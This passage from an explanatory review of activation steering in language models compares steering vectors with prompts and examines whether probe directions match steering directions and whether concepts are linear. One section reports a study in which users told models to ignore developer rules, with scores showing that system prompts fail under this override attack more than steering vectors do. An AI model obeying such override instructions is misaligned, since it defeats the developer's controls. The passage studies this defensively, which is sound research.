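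Geometry explains part of this. For example, the activations (1, 5) and (1, −5), from two different contexts, point in nearly opposite directions. Adding 5 to the first coordinate of each gives (6, 5) and (6, −5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding 50 instead gives (51, 5) and (51, −5), and the similarity rises to 0.98. Layers in these models rescale an activation before processing it, so its direction is mainly what matters. At high steering strength, the later layers therefore receive almost the same input in every context, and the output no longer depends much on the prompt.

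Weak steering can be nearly harmless. According to Braun's review, steering at strengths of 1 and −1 in the original CAA experiments lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, while large multiples made the text visibly worse. A published steering score usually reflects the best compromise found by searching over strengths. Someone who reuses the vector on a new task without repeating the search should expect worse results.

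Prompts also have side effects, such as the loss of accuracy when they shorten a model's reasoning. But a model can apply an instruction only where it is relevant, whereas a fixed steering vector affects every token it is applied to. The methods that adapt steering strength to each input are meant to make steering similarly selective.

### Where prompts fail or cannot be used

The case for steering is strongest when someone can talk the model out of its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by suppressing concepts instead of adding them. They scored answers as AxBench does, but reversed the concept rating. In the ordinary test, a system prompt told the model to avoid the concept. In the attack test, the developer forbade 20 simple features of the text, and the user told the model to ignore that rule. The table compares a RePS vector with a system prompt placed before the user's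 message.

| Model | Ordinary: prompt | Ordinary: vector | Under attack: prompt | Under attack: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.100 | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The prompt worked better than the vector until a user tried to override it, when it did much worse. It also became less effective as the models grew. The team suggests that a model that follows instructions well also follows the instruction to ignore earlier ones. A user's message cannot switch off a vector, though it can still change the activations to which the vector is added. The vector's advantage under attack also depends on the layer. At layer 31 of Gemma-2 9B, it scored 0.518 under attack, slightly below the prompt.

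The team also tried a longer attack that filled the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour. On Gemma-3 12B, the vector resisted this attack far better than a system prompt placed at the start, and about as well as one repeated after the user's message. However, the model tends to reveal the contents of a repeated prompt, whereas a vector contains no text to reveal.

Instructions can also fail when nobody is attacking the model, as they did in the hiring study once the prompts included realistic company details. But on the age questions in BBQ, a one-line prompt worked better than steering.

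Developers can use steering and prompting together. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that adding steering to a prompt made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, although some models' answers became less coherent. It makes sense to try a prompt first, because it takes little effort and needs no access to the model's internals, and to add a steering vector if tests show a failure that better wording doesn't fix.

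The comparison with prompting matters less for research, because steering can test a direction's effect even if the resulting text is worse. Prompting a model to write about baseball reveals little about how the model represents baseball.

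## Whether a direction corresponds to one concept

When researchers call a vector "the truth direction" or "the refusal direction", they may mean that a linear classifier can read the concept along it, that the model uses it to compute its output, or that moving activations along it changes that concept and nothing else. Evidence that a concept is readable does not establish the other two claims, though people often treat it as if it did. For example, a direction can work very well for reading a concept but poorly for changing it.

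### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, t + f and f. The value of t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while f measures how formal the text is and ranges from −3 to 3 in both groups. A true statement in very informal language has the activation (−2, −3), and a false one in very formal language has (2, 3), so t + f has the wrong sign in both cases. Subtracting f from t + f gives t, so the best probe has the direction (1, −1).

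Adding this direction to the false statement's activation gives (3, 2), so t = 1 and f = 2. The statement now registers as true, but the text has also become less formal. The difference in means is (2, 0), because formality averages out. Adding that to the original activation instead gives (4, 3), which changes t to 1 and leaves f at 3. Correcting for formality makes the probe better at detecting truth, but it also means that steering with the probe's direction changes formality. If no later layer uses t, the probe still works perfectly, but changing t has no effect on the output.

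Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this conflict in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

where d is the difference in means, Σ is a matrix that records how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, as a good probe does, and a very large λ gives d itself. In the example above, the series runs from (1, −1) through (2, −1) to (1, 0). They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences equally, so that no direction could win just by pushing harder.

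The best directions for reading truthfulness and sentiment were near the probe end of the series, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. In all three models, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means. On truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. On sentiment, the probe steered about as well as the difference in means, so how much weaker steering is with a probe depends on the concept.

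Directions for reading also transferred between models better than directions for steering. After a translation fitted on neutral text, a probe from one model kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the other model's own probe. A translated difference in means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons it kept less than the probe did. The translation may cause part of that loss.

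Steering sometimes has no useful effect even though a probe reads the concept well. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical question answering, a probe recognised a type of failure with over 80% accuracy, but two versions of steering with the probe changed the model's accuracy by only −0.4 and −1.7 points, which could be chance. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers an explanation based on 24 families of binary concepts. Steering with a difference in means works if the model's own output layer, applied directly to a middle-layer activation, can distinguish the two sides of the concept. If only a separately trained probe can do so, the information is present but not in a form that the vector can push towards the output.

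A direction may also capture something different from what its name implies. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" by contrasting questions for which a model gave no correct answer in six attempts with questions for which it gave at least one. But the model had declined to answer 68 to 92% of the questions in the first group, so the direction mostly separated declining from answering correctly. Steering along it raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points for uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points for errors that the model repeated confidently, so the direction doesn't track whether an answer is wrong.

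A single name, such as "risk-taking", can also refer to two different things. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of building a steering vector in four models. The directions that changed how the models described their own risk-taking on questionnaires were largely separate from those that changed how much risk they took in tasks. A vector tested only on questionnaires may therefore not control the behaviour.

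### Scaling and adding

The linear representation hypothesis is that each concept takes up a single dimension and that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the linear behaviour matters more, and divides it into two assumptions.

*Intensity as scaling* means that a longer vector represents more of a concept, or more confidence that it is present. A text that is probably about Monday should have a shorter "Monday" component than a text that names the day. *Composition as addition* means that a model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, so it represents informal feedback as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informality. Increasing a steering strength relies on the scaling assumption, and combining steering vectors, as GCAV does, relies on the addition assumption.

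Even if both assumptions hold, they don't explain how a network represents relationships between concepts, such as which color belongs to which shape. A red square next to a blue circle involves the same four concepts as a blue square next to a red circle, so adding the four concept vectors would give the same result for both scenes. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argue in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that methods for finding concept vectors are incomplete without an account of how networks represent these relationships.

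### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt tested both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), using vectors he trained by gradient descent. To test scaling, he trained a single vector v that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. If scaling changed only the intensity, a higher strength would make the text more negative until the writing broke down, but here changing the strength changes the task.

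To test whether adding vectors combines their effects, Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer well for their own task. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, steers for a third task unrelated to either, rather than a mixture of the first two.

A small calculation shows how a network can behave this way. Neural networks contain non-linear steps, and a common one is max(0, x), which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If x is the strength of the steering vector, the combination

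max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

equals 1 at x = 2 and 0 whenever x is below 1 or above 3. Later layers that computed this would respond to a strength of 2 and ignore a strength of 4, and another combination could do the opposite. For two vectors with strengths x and y, max(0, x + y − 1) is 0 if only one of them is present at a strength of 1, and 1 if both are. This is only an illustration, but it shows that nothing in a network's design guarantees that a direction keeps its meaning when someone scales it or adds another.

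### Are trained vectors a fair test?

One objection is that Hewitt deliberately searched for vectors with these properties. Gradient descent can find vectors for very strange purposes, such as producing the random strings in Subramani's experiments, so finding one may reveal little about the concepts a model normally represents. A difference in means is computed from activations on real text, so it might behave more regularly.

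Hewitt anticipates this and sees no reason to call a difference in means or an autoencoder feature more natural than a trained vector. The average of many activations is also an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and trained vectors tend to steer better and damage the text less. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness formally and show that the definition avoids his counterexamples.

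This is a good reply to the many people who now steer with trained vectors, since they can't assume that a vector tested at one strength will mean the same thing at another. It is less convincing as an argument about what models represent, because a vector could steer well by pushing activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches.

Researchers could settle much of this by experiment. They could take difference-in-means vectors for many concepts, vary their strength within the range that ordinary text produces, and check whether unrelated behaviours appear. They could also add pairs of these vectors and count how often the result is something other than a mixture. If such failures were rare, Hewitt's vectors would look like exceptions found only by searching for them, but if they were common, the two assumptions would be unsafe for ordinary steering too. In a comment on his essay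 *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith agrees that it is hard to design experiments that test the linear representation hypothesis in isolation, and suggests making their design more of a research priority.

One could also define a natural vector as one that the network itself adds to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when a prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote one of the Gospels. The two inputs have little in common, but the neuron's contribution is the same. This is some evidence that the vectors a model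 adds are more orderly than those gradient descent can find, although the study didn't test what happens when someone scales them or adds them together.

### Which form of the hypothesis is in doubt

Hewitt's experiments do little to undermine the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear, and he says that some directions may be truly linear. He criticizes the habit of relying on linearity for any concept, which would be justified only if something close to the strong form, that all concepts are linear, were true.

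In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) considers the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, since finding many linear concepts doesn't show that the rest are linear. For example, a chess program could follow the rule for moving a knight without having a direction for it. The rule might be implicit in how the circuits that choose a move work together. A model may also use internal quantities that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise in the text, such as a counter for the steps of a procedure.

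Hewitt's results show that some directions don't correspond to a single concept, though they don't refute the claim that every concept has a direction. The first point matters more to someone using a steering vector, because success at one task and one strength doesn't establish what the vector represents.

### Days of the week

Researchers have studied how models represent the days of the week in ordinary text. The days show that a concept may need more than one direction. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days far apart, although Monday follows Sunday. A circle would put them next to each other, but it needs two directions.

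In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such structures by grouping similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. They wanted features that can't be split into simpler ones that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in a circle in calendar order, and the months in another.

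To test whether models use these circular arrangements of days and months, researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days, and Llama 3 8B solved 29. On similar problems about months, Mistral solved 125 of 144 and Llama solved 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day or month to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, which is good evidence that the models use the circle. GPT-2 also has a circle for days but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so finding such a structure in a model does not show that the model can do the related task.

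When concepts lie on a circle, adding the same vector to each one can't move them all one step forward. Suppose a model placed spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The step from spring to summer is (−1, 1). Adding it to autumn gives (−2, 1), which is outside the circle and closer to summer than to winter. To move forward from any season, one has to rotate the activation.

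A circular representation of days can still be linear in Olah's sense. Each day has its own direction from the centre, and a longer vector in that direction can represent a stronger or more certain reference to that day. The concept then has several dimensions, but scaling and adding vectors is still meaningful.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) provide evidence for intensity as scaling in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the uncertainty grew, the activations moved inwards along one day's direction rather than around the circle towards the other day. When the wording favoured neither day, the activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt expressed certainty.

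The team also took thousands of web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations together and left their arrangement intact, which is roughly what composition as addition predicts. Both assumptions therefore seem reasonable approximations for this concept in ordinary text.

They are less reliable between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. However, phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02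 hours. A push of the same size along a separate early–late direction, outside the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

When the team moved activations around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. The change was smoother in a late layer. Days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. But the result suggests that steering to a point between two known activations is risky, because that point may not represent an intermediate concept.

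### Why one vector works on some inputs and not others

Braun found that a vector that steers well on average can still push some answers the wrong way. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) attributes this to overlap between concepts. The hypothesis still assumes that each concept has a fixed direction, but it does not require the directions of independent concepts to be perpendicular. They cannot all be perpendicular when a model has more concepts than dimensions.

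The hypothesis starts from a single input. Let r be its representation, and let r_c be the representation of a fluent output that expresses the target concept. The ideal push for this input is

v_d = r_c − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

where a₁ to aₙ are the directions of all the concepts involved and α₁ to αₙ are the amounts by which they change. The line along v_d is the axis of the cylinder. Individual concepts may also pull sideways, at right angles to the axis, but these sideways parts must cancel out because the total is v_d.

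A real steering vector comes from many examples, so it usually lies off the axis for any particular input. Suppose v_d is (4, 0), of which the target concept contributes (3, 2) and another concept (1, −2). The steering vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) are equally close to the axis, but (4, 1) leans towards the target concept and (4, −1) towards the other, so the hypothesis predicts that the target concept will appear more readily with (4, 1). Gao and colleagues call the favourable sideways directions a sensitive sector. Knowing v_d is not enough to locate this sector, because v_d would be the same if the target concept contributed (3, −2) and the other (1, 2), but the prediction would be reversed.

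The team tested this with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They split each steering vector into a part along the input's axis and a sideways part, then gradually shrank the sideways part. When the sideways part was larger, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also became incoherent sooner. This matches the prediction that the sideways part makes an output more sensitive to steering and less stable.

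They also predicted how easily a concept can be steered from the angle θ between the steering vector and the axis:

steerability ∝ ‖v_d‖^(m+n) · sin^m θ · cos^n θ

with the same positive exponents m and n for every input. The measured steerability correlated with this expression, and the correlation had a single peak as the team varied the total exponent. But they chose the exponents that gave the highest correlation, which makes the test easier to pass. Taken literally, the formula also gives zero when θ is zero, although the same theory treats a push straight along the axis as ideal. It can therefore be no more than an approximation for vectors that miss the axis.

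In the last test, inputs with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths before the concept appeared (correlation −0.034). This result fits the claim that nobody can predict the sensitive sector from the axis, but it would also occur if the variation between inputs had some other cause. The hypothesis also assumes that concept directions are fixed, so it does not explain how one vector could switch between four tasks as its strength changes. If the hypothesis is right about overlap, better vectors can raise the average success rate, but some inputs will remain unpredictable.
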